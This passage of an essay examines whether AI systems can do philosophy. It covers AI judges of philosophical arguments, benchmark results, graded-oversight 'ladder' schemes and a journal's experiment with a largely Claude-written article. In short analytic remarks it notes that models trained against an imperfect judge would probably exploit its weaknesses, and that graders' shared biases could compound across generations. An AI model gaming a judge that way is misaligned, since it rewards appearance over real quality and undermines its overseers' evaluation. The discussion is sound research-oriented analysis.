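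An eliminative materialist could accept the second claim and argue in the other direction that, since eliminative materialism is true, there couldn't be such a duplicate. Both arguments are valid. Philosophers like to say that one person's proof is another person's refutation of a premise. This is possible because, when an argument with *n* premises is valid, the premises and the denial of the conclusion are *n* + 1 claims that can't all be true. Any *n* of those claims make a valid argument against the remaining one. So a machine that discovered the conflict about free will would have discovered four arguments at once, with no logical reason to prefer any of them. The conclusion of one is that nobody is responsible for anything, and the conclusion of another is that determinism is false.

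Even many arguments together can leave a huge number of positions open. Suppose a machine finds ten valid arguments, each with two premises and a conclusion, and no claim appears in more than one argument. There are eight ways to accept or reject the three claims in an argument, and the argument rules out only one, accepting both premises while rejecting the conclusion. That leaves 7¹⁰ = 282,475,249 consistent positions on the thirty claims, out of about 1.07 billion combinations. Real arguments share premises, so together they usually rule out more, but choosing among the remaining positions requires more than logic.

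One solution is to get the premises from whoever is asking. In the Daily Nous post about Sophi, an imaginary assistant, the user asks Sophi to rank the routes by how well they fit his own "presets". This works if he has settled views, but he often may not. *Where Intuitions Conflict* (Weinberg 2026) describes Joshua Knobe's hypothesis that philosophical questions are hard largely because each person has intuitions that pull in opposite directions, rather than because different people have different intuitions, as we tend to assume.

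An experiment that Knobe and Shaun Nichols published in 2007 suggests how this could happen. They described a universe in which everything, including people's decisions, is completely determined by what came before. When they asked whether anyone in that universe could be fully morally responsible, 86% of the participants said no. They told other participants about a man there who kills his wife and three children to be with his secretary, and 72% said he was fully responsible. Since different people answered the two questions, this is only indirect evidence of a conflict within one person. But if Knobe is right, a user who has to fill in a preset about determinism and responsibility faces the same question the argument began with.

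Sophi's other ranking, by support within the profession, avoids this difficulty but judges routes by their popularity. In Aristotle's day, such a ranking would probably have favored routes that relied on the doctrine of natural slavery.

People can choose between opposing arguments by judging which claims are more credible. G. E. Moore thought he was more certain that he had hands than he could be of any philosophical premise that implied he didn't know it. That is a good reason to reject one of the sceptic's premises instead of accepting the conclusion. Arguments can make such a judgement more or less reasonable, as they do in reflective equilibrium, but at some point they depend on premises that someone finds credible without argument. A machine could make judgements of that kind too, but it would then be doing more than searching for arguments, and the number of arguments it had examined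 would be no evidence that its judgements were right.

Perhaps AI need not settle the big choices. Another commenter on Kaufman's essay expects it to help philosophers agree on small truths, such as that a big view has an unexpected consequence or that two small views are incompatible. Completed philosophy would then look like a collection of mathematical systems, in which the theorems depend on the starting axioms. The commenter asks Kaufman what the point of philosophy is if there are no philosophical truths, and why AI wouldn't help find them if there are some. This seems a good reply on behalf of equilibrists. But a juror who needs to know whether the defendant is really to blame would learn what follows from each starting point and still have to pick one.

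### Relevance and importance

Nobody has a formal rule that allows only the inferences worth making. "Lima is in Peru, so either Lima is in Peru or mice are fish" is a valid inference, and a machine could produce others like it forever. Some logicians have tried to exclude irrelevant inferences by changing the rules. In their systems, the premises of a good inference must share some content with its conclusion, so a contradiction no longer implies everything. But the inference about Lima passes that test, since its premise and conclusion both mention Lima.

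Judging importance depends even less on logic. Arithmetic is enough to show that, on the critical-level view of populations, adding six people in torment is better than adding a hundred people with decent lives. But to see that this is a serious problem for the view, one has to know what people want from a theory of population ethics. Strohmaier reports that AI models tend to dwell on minor technical points. He once reviewed a computer science paper, clearly written by a model, that overemphasized negligible details and put important information in the appendices.

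Strohmaier doesn't think this matters when the models are used to search for counterexamples, since nobody needs to enjoy the prose. That is fair about the prose, but a sense of proportion is also useful in a search, for deciding which of several thousand counterexamples to follow up.

None of this shows that machines can't judge relevance and importance. People learn which objections matter from teachers, from reading and from having their own work ignored, and a model can learn from a much larger record of what philosophers found worth answering. One model has already done better than a leading political scientist at choosing questions in his own field. So this is a good objection to the idea that philosophy is generating arguments and checking their logic, but a much weaker one to the idea that machines could do philosophy well. However, the record only shows which objections philosophers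 took seriously, and they may have ignored some of the best.

### What a machine can't feel

Kaufman asks how a language model could help a philosopher understand things the model "cannot feel, see, hear, or care about". He argues that beauty, value, obligation and virtue all presuppose human feelings and perceptions. If some premises come from experience, a machine without experience would have no access to them.

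Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision scientist who saw no colours at all, is a helpful comparison. He knew a great deal about the physics of light and the cells in the eye, but he wrote that none of this helped him to understand what colours are really like. He could do good research on colour, and his condition was no handicap on most questions about it, but he had to rely on other people when the question was what it is like to see red.

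A machine without experience might know about pain only in the way that Nordby, a vision scientist who saw no colour, knew about colour. It could still find the contradiction in the axioms of Gödel's ontological argument or work out what each theory implies about Parfit's populations. But it would have to take some premises from people in the philosophy of mind, aesthetics and parts of ethics.

Bentham's Bulldog has two replies. One is that models trained on human writing will pick up many human intuitions, and current models already classify pointless, intense pain as bad. This covers judgements that people have written down, but it is less reassuring about new cases, where a model has nothing to copy and must predict how people would react. People could help by reacting to some of these cases themselves, but not to millions of them.

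The other reply is that if philosophers need to be conscious to answer some questions, people should build conscious AIs to answer them. But to do that on purpose, somebody would first have to know which machines are conscious, which is one of the questions the machines were supposed to help answer. There is also a moral difficulty, because a machine that knew from experience why pain is bad would have to be able to feel pain, and people would need a good reason to build one.

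## Judging philosophy without an answer key

A machine that writes thousands of arguments is only useful if someone can tell which ones are good. Developers need a judge during reinforcement learning, when a model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly. They often need one again once the model is in use, to pick the best of its attempts. A proof checker can do both jobs in mathematics, but in philosophy the judge has to be a person or another model, and either can be wrong.

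Even a fairly good judge will accept mostly bad arguments if good ones are rare enough. Suppose a machine writes 10,000 arguments, of which 1% are good, and a judge classifies arguments correctly 90% of the time. The judge accepts 90 of the 100 good arguments and 990 of the 9,900 bad ones, so only one in twelve of the arguments it accepts is good.

The 1% figure is plausible. In the comments on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, Kenny Easwaran describes a conversation with someone at OpenAI who had generated about 1,000 mathematical papers with AI in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of open problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading. The report is second-hand, and in mathematics a proof checker can at least remove the mistakes.

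More judges would help if their mistakes were unrelated. Given 100 good arguments and 9,900 bad ones, two judges who are each right 90% of the time would both accept 81 of the good arguments and 99 of the bad ones. If a third such judge also had to agree, those numbers would fall to about 73 and 10. But if all three make the same mistakes, the second and third add nothing. Models that learned from much the same text probably share many of their mistakes.

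Real judges can also be much too lenient. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted far more counterexamples than the philosophers who rated the same ones for Drucker and Mahowald. Their figures imply that it accepted about 88% of the counterexamples a typical rater accepted and 47% of those the rater rejected. At those rates, it would accept 88 of the 100 good arguments in the example above and about 4,660 of the bad ones. The comparison may slightly overstate the model's leniency, because the raters often disagreed with each other and some of the counterexamples they rejected may have been good.

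A judge's mistakes are more serious when its scores are used to train a model than when they are only used to filter arguments. If the judge overrates arguments that sound learned, a filter will let through the ones that happen to sound that way, while a model in training will be rewarded for sounding learned and will do it more and more.

### Rating objections instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues wrote *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* in September 2025 to find out how well models can judge philosophy. Nobody knows whether utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much well-being as possible, is true, so nobody can mark a model right or wrong for accepting it. But people can often agree on whether an objection to it is good, especially if they know what the objection is a reply to.

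Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism. Bob could object that pushing a man off a bridge to save five people seems wrong, or that the theory gives no clear advice if the universe contains infinitely many happy people, because adding another doesn't make the total any larger. Both objections are sensible. But if Alice has said she is only discussing finite populations, the second is nearly irrelevant, and if she has already replied to the bridge case, repeating it is weak. We can say this without deciding whether Alice is right. Cooper and colleagues also point out that opponents in a debate often recognise the same arguments as important, and that philosophy textbooks mostly teach arguments.

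The dataset contains 442 positions and 951 critiques of them, on subjects including ethics, decision theory, the mind and politics. The positions come from books, blogs, student essays and other sources, and language models wrote about half of the critiques. Some critiques are in the dataset because the best model judges disagreed about them, which makes the test harder. Six people gave 1,458 ratings between them, 946 of which came from Emery Cooper. A short critique usually took five to fifteen minutes to rate. Each rating consists of seven scores from 0 to 1:

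- *Centrality*: how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- *Strength*: how far the critique refutes those claims.
- *Correctness*: how much of what the critique says is true.
- *Clarity*: how well a careful reader can pin down what it means.
- *Dead weight*: how much of it contributes nothing.
- *Single issue*: whether it sticks to one point.
- *Overall*: how good it is, all things considered.

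Strength multiplied by centrality measures how much of the position the critique refutes. Suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would make Z true. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. A critic who completely refutes X lowers this to 50%, a fall of a third. The critique has a strength of 1 but a centrality of only about a third, so it refutes about a third of the position.

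The scores can also differ when a critique makes only trivial points, because it can be correct and still worthless. The rubric gives no credit for appeals to authority, so "most philosophers reject dualism" gets a strength of 0 as an objection to the view that the mind isn't physical.

Ratings like these suit an equilibrist, who wants to know what one must accept or give up to hold each position. They are less directly useful to someone who wants true answers. Argle and Bargle could agree on how to rate every objection to the theory of holes and still disagree about whether to accept the theory.

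### A wrong verdict on Aunt Dahlia

One position is an argument about Aunt Dahlia that is supposed to derive an "ought" from purely descriptive premises. One critique is that the first premise, that Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique is that the second premise, that all her beliefs are true, is normative. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

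Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9. In its explanation, it correctly described the premise as a report of someone's belief, but then said that the premise "smuggles in normative content" through what Dahlia believes, and called this a well-known fallacy. The premise is still descriptive, because anyone can report a belief without sharing it.

The bad critique is easy to overrate because most philosophers would agree with its conclusion that the argument doesn't get from "is" to "ought". A judge who checked only the conclusion would accept the critique. A model trained with this judge would get almost as much reward for pointing to the word "ought" as for finding the premise that causes the problem.

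Cooper and colleagues describe the mistake as fairly typical, in that the model reached a wrong conclusion without thinking very much. Showing models a few examples first made them reason more thoroughly, which prevented some of the failures but not all.

### How far the raters agreed

The ratings would be of little use if they only recorded one person's taste. Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld both rated the same 209 critiques. On a measure that combines the differences on all the scales, where 0 means identical ratings, Oesterheld differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average, and GPT-5, the best model at the time, by 0.208. Comparisons with two other raters gave similar results.

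In a further test, four people rated the same 52 critiques and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours discussing their disagreements, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed with it. The raters differed from the eventual group average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the average includes each person's ratings but not GPT-5's. Cooper's difference from the average fell from 0.123 to 0.077 after a recheck of the ratings before any discussion, so some of the early disagreement was probably due to haste rather than differing philosophical judgments.

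Three large disagreements remained. One concerned an argument that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares somebody born without legs with somebody whose government removed their legs at birth. Both face the same limits all their lives, so it seems strange to say that only the second is unfree to walk. The raters' overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, because they disagreed about how compelling the comparison was. Further discussion probably wouldn't have settled this.

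On another critique, the raters largely agreed about its strength even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. This is good evidence that people can sometimes judge reasoning separately from its conclusion. But four of the six raters wrote the paper together, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have given different results. I expect people from different philosophical traditions would agree less, because they often disagree about what counts as a clear statement.

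### How the models scored

Cooper and colleagues ranked the models by whether they put critiques of the same position in the right order. A model loses nothing for a correct order. For a wrong one, it loses the difference between the human scores. Reversing critiques that Cooper scored 0.9 and 0.1 costs 0.8, while reversing two that she scored 0.45 and 0.43 costs only 0.02. These are some of the averages:

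| Judge | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random guessing | 0.173 |

The margins of error are around 0.02, so the order of the top few models means little. But models that do better on other tests generally did better here too. This wasn't guaranteed, since safety training could have made the more recent models reluctant to question widely accepted ideas.

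Extra reasoning made little difference. With "thinking" mode on, Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. The prompt already told every model to think step by step, so the comparison shows only that reasoning beyond that didn't help much. Cooper and colleagues guess that models learn this kind of reasoning mainly from mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy.

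*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) also found that models have trouble judging arguments. It combines 33 existing datasets into 46 tasks that test five skills. GPT-4.1, the best of the eleven models tested, scored at most 0.477 out of 1 for judging the quality of arguments, compared with 0.560 for recognising fallacies and other patterns of reasoning, and 0.664 for tasks such as telling which side an argument is on. The comparison is rough because the tasks offer different numbers of possible answers, which makes some easier to guess than others. Using a larger model from the same family also improved scores least for judging quality. One model, Mistral-22b, tended to choose the more favourable label, a leniency like that of Drucker and Mahowald's judge.

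Step-by-step reasoning improved the quality judgements of nine of the eleven models. This doesn't contradict the other result, because Ajjour and colleagues compared step-by-step reasoning with answering straight away. Their benchmark isn't specifically about philosophy, and all the models they tested are now old.

### Newer judges

Models have improved a good deal since then. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an enlarged dataset called LMCA, with 560 positions and 1,461 critiques. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, questions about decision theory make up 20%, and the remaining 20% measures consistency. For instance, a model shouldn't give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone.

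In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the index, where random guessing scores 0. Companies have released stronger models since then, so the best score may be out of date. The highest achievable score is probably about 91, because the human ratings are noisy. Scores on the index have risen steadily since late 2024. According to Epoch AI, the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, and even an excellent judge would get only about 85. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach the ceiling on LMCA around August 2027.

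Extra reasoning may also have become more useful. In a small test in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026), it reduced Claude Opus 4.8's ranking error from 0.065 to 0.050.

The main experiment in that post trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.6-27B, on a few hundred of the expert ratings. Before training, the model gave scores of 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques that the expert considered almost worthless, and to 10% of equally bad critiques by people. After training, it gave none of them such a high score. Training also closed about half the gap between Qwen and Opus.

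The model may have achieved this result just by learning to recognise machine prose. Most model-written critiques in the dataset are weak and most of the long human ones are strong, so a judge could do well by guessing who wrote each one. But the trained model kept its advantage on critiques with new wording, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation. According to the post, models trained to score well with such a judge would still probably find ways to exploit its weaknesses. Nobody has yet reported training a model against this judge.

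These scores all measure agreement with experts, so they can show that a model has caught up with the experts but not that it has overtaken them. If a model notices a flaw that every rater missed, the test counts this as a mistake. This limit matters because, as Carlsmith expects, AIs will face philosophical questions that people can't answer for them.

### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog describes a way past this limit. Philosophers grade AIs' reasoning, and developers use the grades to improve the AIs. This should produce AIs that are somewhat better at philosophy than most philosophers. Those AIs then grade the next generation, which grades the one after that, and so on.

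The plan assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can write. Many readers can see that Parfit's work is very good, though they couldn't have produced it, just as people can recognise a great pianist without being one. But Parfit's readers have had decades of other people's responses to guide them. Hume complained that his *Treatise*, now one of the most admired books in philosophy, "fell dead-born from the press" in 1739. There may also be great philosophers we don't know about because nobody ever recognised their work.

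Judging an objection also often takes the same ability as making one. To see why the first critique of the Dahlia argument fails, you have to notice the difference between reporting a belief and sharing it. A proof checker doesn't have to make distinctions like that. Claude Opus 4.5 produced some excellent counterexamples but was a poor judge of them, which is the opposite of what the ladder needs. The Qwen experiment is more encouraging, because so few ratings produced a much better judge.

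Even if philosophers can grade AIs that are slightly better at philosophy than they are, the graders at every later stage must also be able to grade AIs slightly better than themselves. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be a bit surprising if this ability suddenly disappeared. But it might shrink gradually, and the people at the first stage would find that hard to notice.

Errors can also build up. If each generation has a 95% chance of grading the next one soundly, the chance that ten in a row do so is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A grader who is sometimes too harsh and sometimes too generous may be about right on average, but a bias that the graders share wouldn't cancel out. If the first graders slightly overrate confident writing, the next generation will write more confidently, and may also come to expect confidence from the generation it grades.

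People could guard against this by checking every stage in ways that don't require them to be the better philosophers. They could hide known mistakes in arguments and see whether the graders find them. They could also look for inconsistent probabilities, which are errors no matter who states them. With a system like Clay's Pensatura, which records the parts of each argument separately, a person might check one small step of an argument they could never have thought of. These checks wouldn't help much in catching a premise that is false but plausible.

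The ladder also assumes that more skilful reasoning leads towards the truth. Bentham's Bulldog wants philosophers to grade skill rather than agreement, but admits that an ideal Kantian may be no better or worse a philosopher than an ideal utilitarian. If so, the ladder would produce ever more skilful defenders of both views. That would satisfy an equilibrist, but it wouldn't help a government decide what to do.

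The reply is that people already know things that consistency alone can't establish. For example, we know that the universe is billions of years old, not five minutes old with misleading evidence of a long past. So good reasoning must involve more than avoiding contradictions, and AIs could presumably learn the rest. This is plausible for examples that nearly everyone accepts, but it gives less reason for hope about questions that the most skilful people have disagreed on for centuries.

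Bentham's Bulldog also suggests training several AIs separately and trusting them where they agree. As with the three judges, this works only to the extent that their mistakes are unrelated, and AIs that started with the same philosophers' grades would share at least one source of error.

### Trusting what works elsewhere

Bentham's Bulldog says a plan by Carl Shulman is arguably the most promising. Developers would build several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. The AIs might differ in how much weight they give intuitions, whether they rely on judgements about particular cases or on general principles, and how much accuracy they would give up for a simpler theory. People would test them all on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then put philosophical questions to whichever did best.

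This plan is attractive mainly because it doesn't need anyone who can judge philosophy. It would also expose bad habits such as overconfidence. For example, an AI that is right only 60% of the time when it claims to be 90% sure should be less confident in its views on free will too.

But some constitutions would get the same score and still disagree about ethics. Imagine two AIs that differ only in how much weight they give to the intuition that it is wrong to push the man off the bridge. They would prove the same theorems and make the same weather forecasts. People could not choose between them by asking checkable questions, however many they asked.

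Even when the test favours one constitution, the lesson may not apply to philosophy. An AI that prefers simple theories would probably do well in physics, but that doesn't mean it should prefer simple moral theories. Bernard Williams thought moral philosophers already simplified too much. The plan assumes an answer to this dispute, which we might have expected it to help settle.

The evidence on whether skill carries over is mixed. Models that are stronger overall have been better judges of philosophical arguments, which supports Shulman's plan. Ajjour and colleagues found that one model, DeepSeek-R1-32b, rated arguments better after training on 45 other tasks than after training on that task itself, scoring 0.562 instead of 0.513. But Qwen3-32b did much worse after training on the other tasks, scoring 0.280 instead of 0.388. These tests measure skill at assessing arguments, so they can't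 show whether an AI that does well in science will also start from the right moral intuitions.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the right starting points may be necessary, and hopes that superintelligent AIs would have better ones because they would lack common human biases. For instance, people often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers. But philosophers disagree about which intuitions are biases. Some think Parfit's repugnant conclusion, about an enormous population, seems repugnant only because nobody can imagine so many people. Others think the intuition is sound. If an AI accepted the conclusion, we couldn't tell from its scientific record whether it had overcome a bias or missed something important.

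A fairer test might use questions that seemed philosophical until somebody answered them. Developers could give an AI only texts from before the answer was discovered and see whether it reasoned its way to the right view about, say, atoms. But there aren't many such questions, and they all turned out to have answers people could check.

One reader of the essay predicted that a superintelligence will announce that there are no objective moral truths, and that philosophers such as Bentham's Bulldog will refuse to believe it. The philosophers might have a point. If the AI gave an argument they could follow, they ought to consider it. But if their only reason to believe it was the AI's excellent record in physics and forecasting, they could reasonably ask why that record should count for so much in ethics.

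### Whether it matters who wrote it

Readers have never judged philosophy by the argument alone. They also look at who wrote it and where it appeared, and these clues have become more valuable now that, as Weinberg reports, AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals. In July 2026 Eric Schwitzgebel used this to argue that journals should reject philosophy written by AI. Daily Nous quotes the argument at length. It goes roughly like this:

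1. Readers don't have the time or the expertise to judge every argument purely on its merits.
2. So they need evidence about which texts are likely to be good.
3. Human experts think better than language models, and choose their words with more sensitivity.
4. So the fact that an expert wrote a text is evidence that it deserves attention.

Schwitzgebel calls this evidence about evidence, and thinks it would count even if a model had produced the same words. We often reason this way. A note saying that your roof is about to collapse deserves more attention if it was written by a roofer than by a stranger who has never seen your house, even if the wording is identical.

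The base-rate example shows how much this could matter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of papers by experts are worth reading, and that a reader judges 90% of good papers and 90% of bad ones correctly. Of 1,000 papers, the reader accepts 270 good ones and 70 bad ones, so about four in five of the accepted papers are worth reading. If 1% of machine papers are good, only about one in twelve of those the same reader accepts would be worth reading.

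Schwitzgebel says an expert can't get round this by approving a text that a model wrote. When people approve a finished text, they accept words that are only roughly right, but they would have looked for better ones if they had been writing it themselves. Before AI, one commenter assumed that a difficult passage would eventually make sense and reward the effort. Now, if Claude wrote the passage, the commenter doesn't know whether there is anything to understand.

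Dale Miller replied that authorship is useful evidence about an unpublished paper found online, but matters much less once a journal such as *Ethics* has accepted the paper. Another commenter agreed that publication would be strong evidence whoever or whatever wrote it. This seems right as long as the referees are good, and it weakens the case for a ban, since journals exist to do the judging that readers can't. But a commenter called Grumpy Logician pointed out that even top journals publish papers of very uneven quality. The author has usually thought about the subject longest, so the author's judgement still adds something to the referees'. Miller accepted this for philosophers one already respects, but not for a stranger. Referees may also become harder to rely on, since some now use AI to write their reports, and one philosophy journal has deliberately published an article written mostly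 by Claude.

Eli Alshanetsky agreed with Schwitzgebel about the evidence but doubted that journals could enforce a rule. Without a public way to verify authorship, editors would have to trust authors' promises or their own sense of what sounds human. Well-known authors would have an advantage, and anonymous review would suffer. In an informal test, Matthew Braham's colleagues identified AI-written text only 53% to 66% of the time, though the test used short hotel reviews, which are formulaic whoever writes them.

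Braham also asked whether we would refuse to read a machine's solution to a great mathematical problem. About a week later, Braham gave the real example of a mathematician who had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, which other mathematicians had simply started checking. Kris Rhodes thought Braham's question missed the point, because readers have to decide whether to look at a text before they know whether the claimed solution is real.

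Patrick Lin objected to the comparison with mathematics because philosophers usually can't check a claim in the same way. Braham replied that they sometimes can. For example, readers can examine Kant's claim that his different formulations of the basic principle of morality are equivalent, which Braham thinks is false. Authorship doesn't matter much when a claim is small and precise enough to check. It matters most for long, subtle papers whose value depends on many judgements that a reader can't check separately.

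Schwitzgebel's third premise may not stay true. One commenter already doubted that human experts always think better than the latest models. If AI papers became more reliable than experts' papers, the same argument would give busy readers a reason to read the AI papers first.

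## How well AI systems do philosophy

Schwitzgebel's case for rejecting AI-written papers assumes that human experts still think better than language models. Researchers have tested how well the models do philosophy, but their tests measure different skills, such as passing for a famous philosopher, judging arguments, and writing arguments that philosophers want to read. A model might be good at one of these and bad at another.

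### Passing for Daniel Dennett

The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote about free will and consciousness for some fifty years. In 2022, with his permission, Eric Schwitzgebel, Anna Strasser and Matthew Crosby further trained the language model GPT-3 on most of his work. Schwitzgebel explained in *Results* (2022), a post on his blog The Splintered Mind, that they wanted to know whether the model could answer philosophical questions as Dennett would.

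The researchers put ten questions to Dennett and then to the model, and kept four of the model's answers to each question without selecting for quality. Participants saw all five answers and had to pick Dennett's, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The paper, published in 2023, reported that 25 experts on Dennett's work got 51% right, well short of the 80% the researchers had expected. Readers of Schwitzgebel's blog did about as well as the experts, and members of the public did little better than chance.

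The experts' score of 51% is well above the 20% expected from guessing among five answers. If an expert either recognises Dennett's answer or guesses blindly, a score of 51% corresponds to recognising about 39% of the answers and guessing the rest (0.39 + 0.61/5 ≈ 0.51). So the experts could often identify Dennett's answer, though much less often than people who had spent years reading him might have hoped.

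The questions covered subjects on which Dennett had published a great deal, so GPT-3 had plenty to copy. It could have fooled the experts without being able to work out what Dennett would have said about a new subject. The test would also have penalised a model for being better than Dennett. If GPT-3 had explained a serious flaw in his theory of consciousness, the experts would have known that Dennett hadn't written the answer.

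In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) tried to use a language model to imitate a population of physicists and philosophers of science. Other researchers had already asked more than 500 of these people how far they agreed with 30 statements about scientific realism, the view that science describes the world as it really is, including things nobody can see. The statements included "Electrons exist" and the claim that unseen objects in physics are only useful fictions. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera told the model to impersonate each person, taking account of their background and beliefs, and asked it about the same statements.

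On average, the impersonators' views were within a few percent of the real ones, though slightly less inclined towards realism and significantly more coherent. But an average can be right even when every individual answer is wrong. If one physicist is certain that electrons exist and another is certain that they don't, a model that portrays both as unsure would get the average exactly right while misrepresenting them both.

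The extra coherence isn't clearly a strength either. Someone who believes in electrons but has doubts about the Big Bang may be confused, or may think the difference matters because physicists can experiment on electrons but not on the Big Bang. An impersonator that makes the two views match leaves out that philosophical distinction.

Researchers can also ask models for their own views. David Freeborn gave several models the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, as described in Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*. Their answers might reveal a bias, but nobody can grade them as right or wrong, because the philosophers who took the survey disagreed about nearly everything.

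### Judgement and advice

Tests of judgement are closer to philosophers' everyday work. On the rated arguments that Cooper and colleagues collected, the best models have steadily moved closer to the experts' scores.

There is less evidence about whether AI philosophy is useful. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on moral dilemmas as slightly more trustworthy and thoughtful than the advice in "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. But the participants didn't have to act on the advice, and developers train chatbots to write answers that readers like. A better study would ask people who took the advice whether they still thought it was good a year later, though people can be satisfied with a decision that was wrong.

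### An article mostly by Claude

In the summer of 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, published an article that Anthropic's model Claude had mostly written. The editors knew this when they published it. Goldstein explained how and why he produced the article in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, a guest post on Daily Nous on 13 August.

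Simon Goldstein, an associate professor at the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of Claude's writing, corrected some errors and approved the drafts. Claude did the rest, and Goldstein compares his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" working with a PhD student in some fields.

*Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* ("Should philosophers use more AI?"), a Swedish opinion piece by Svensson (2026), describes the article as written entirely by Claude. That gives Goldstein too little credit, because even if Claude wrote nearly all the sentences, some of the philosophy was Goldstein's, including the decision about what to argue. OpenAI's models did badly at choosing a question in the comparison with the political scientist Jim Snyder, so Goldstein may have done the part that is hardest for models.

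Goldstein compares himself to a supervisor, but in the laboratory sciences, where a supervisor often hands a student the problem and corrects the drafts, the student is usually the first author. Here Goldstein is the only author. He included a report on how he and Claude had worked together, and the acknowledgements mention Claude. According to Svensson, Jason Brennan, the journal's editor in chief, explained in an email that the publisher, Wiley, doesn't allow AI systems as authors. Almost all journals agree. The usual reason, as *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025) notes, is that language models lack accountability. A model can't be held responsible for an invented quotation, for example.

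"My goal is to discover new, important truths," Goldstein wrote, and he thinks that people who use AI well will discover more of them. He gave other philosophers eight tips for doing the same. His goal is the purest form of the first account of what philosophy is for. On that account, it is hard to see how a machine's help could count against a true conclusion.

Brennan called the publication an experiment. In *Philosophically speaking*, an article on a publishing company's blog, Linacre (2026) says that the journal wanted to start a debate about what scholarship and academic articles are. The editor told Daily Nous that it was reasonable to ask whether journals should require more prominent disclosure when AI has helped this much. He said the journal would watch the comments on Goldstein's post, since they might influence any policy it adopted.

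By 22 September, Svensson had counted more than 340 comments from philosophers who were either furious or delighted. Some agreed with Goldstein that philosophers should use whatever helps them find the truth. Others wanted to resign, move to the forest and write slowly with pen and paper.

Many of the critics found the article wordy, complicated and clumsy. Svensson replies that philosophy has long had this problem. He also answers the complaint that AI only repeats old ideas in new words, saying that few philosophers have had an entirely new idea and that much of their work is interpretation and overviews. Both replies are fair if the question is whether Claude's work is as good as what journals usually print. They don't help much with whether AI could do philosophy better than people, because they only point out that human philosophers have the same faults.

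### What the article is evidence of

*Philosophy & Public Affairs* is hard to get into, but the article's acceptance is weaker evidence of Claude's philosophical ability than an ordinary acceptance would be. The editor knew how Goldstein had produced the article and saw its publication as an experiment, and an editor who wants to run an experiment may be more willing to accept a borderline paper. Readers also see only the attempt that succeeded. The published article would look the same if ninety-nine other philosophers had tried the same thing and given up.

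Claude's contribution is also hard to separate from Goldstein's. To test it, Claude could write a paper on the thesis with nobody to correct it, and a philosopher could write one on the same thesis without using AI. Referees could then read both alongside Goldstein and Claude's joint paper without knowing which was which. If Claude's unaided paper did nearly as well as the joint one, most of the credit should go to the model. But the unaided paper might contain bad mistakes that Goldstein would have caught, which would show that the expert reader was essential. The models' weaknesses in Epoch AI's research tasks suggest that this is a real possibility.

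Still, models have improved a lot since GPT-3. In 2022, a model wrote short answers in the style of a philosopher whose books it had trained on. In 2026, a model wrote most of an article that a leading journal agreed to publish. The journal soon had to decide whether to accept more articles written this way.

### Why the journal then banned such work

On 24 August, eleven days after Goldstein's post, Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reported that the journal had decided to ban AI-authored work. Seth Lazar, an associate editor, explained on X that journals spread new knowledge, but they also identify talented researchers and give them credentials. He said there are many other ways to spread knowledge but few other ways to credential researchers. By "talented", he roughly meant able to do the work alone or with other researchers.

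The unstated step is that an article written mostly by Claude is poor evidence that Goldstein has that kind of talent. This seems right. A hiring committee that reads the article learns that he can choose a thesis and supervise a model, which may be a valuable skill, but not whether he could have written the article himself.

The ban isn't evidence that the experiment produced bad philosophy, because Lazar's argument for keeping Claude's papers out doesn't depend on the papers being bad. The argument would be even stronger if they were brilliant, since they would make a mediocre philosopher look brilliant too. Chess federations similarly don't allow players to consult a computer during a game because the computers are too good.

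The claim that knowledge can spread by other routes is the weaker part of the argument. Goldstein could have put the article on his own website, but far fewer philosophers would have read it. In his argument for human authorship, published in Daily Nous in July, Schwitzgebel says that journals increasingly serve to give evidence that a paper is worth reading. If so, an excellent AI paper published outside a journal may reach almost nobody, which would be a loss for a philosopher who cares mainly about truth.

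*The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* proposes a separate venue where authors would have to disclose how they had used AI. Publication there could show readers that a paper was worth their time without interfering with hiring, since committees could discount it as they saw fit. The venue would need good referees, and they would need to believe that the submissions were worth reading.

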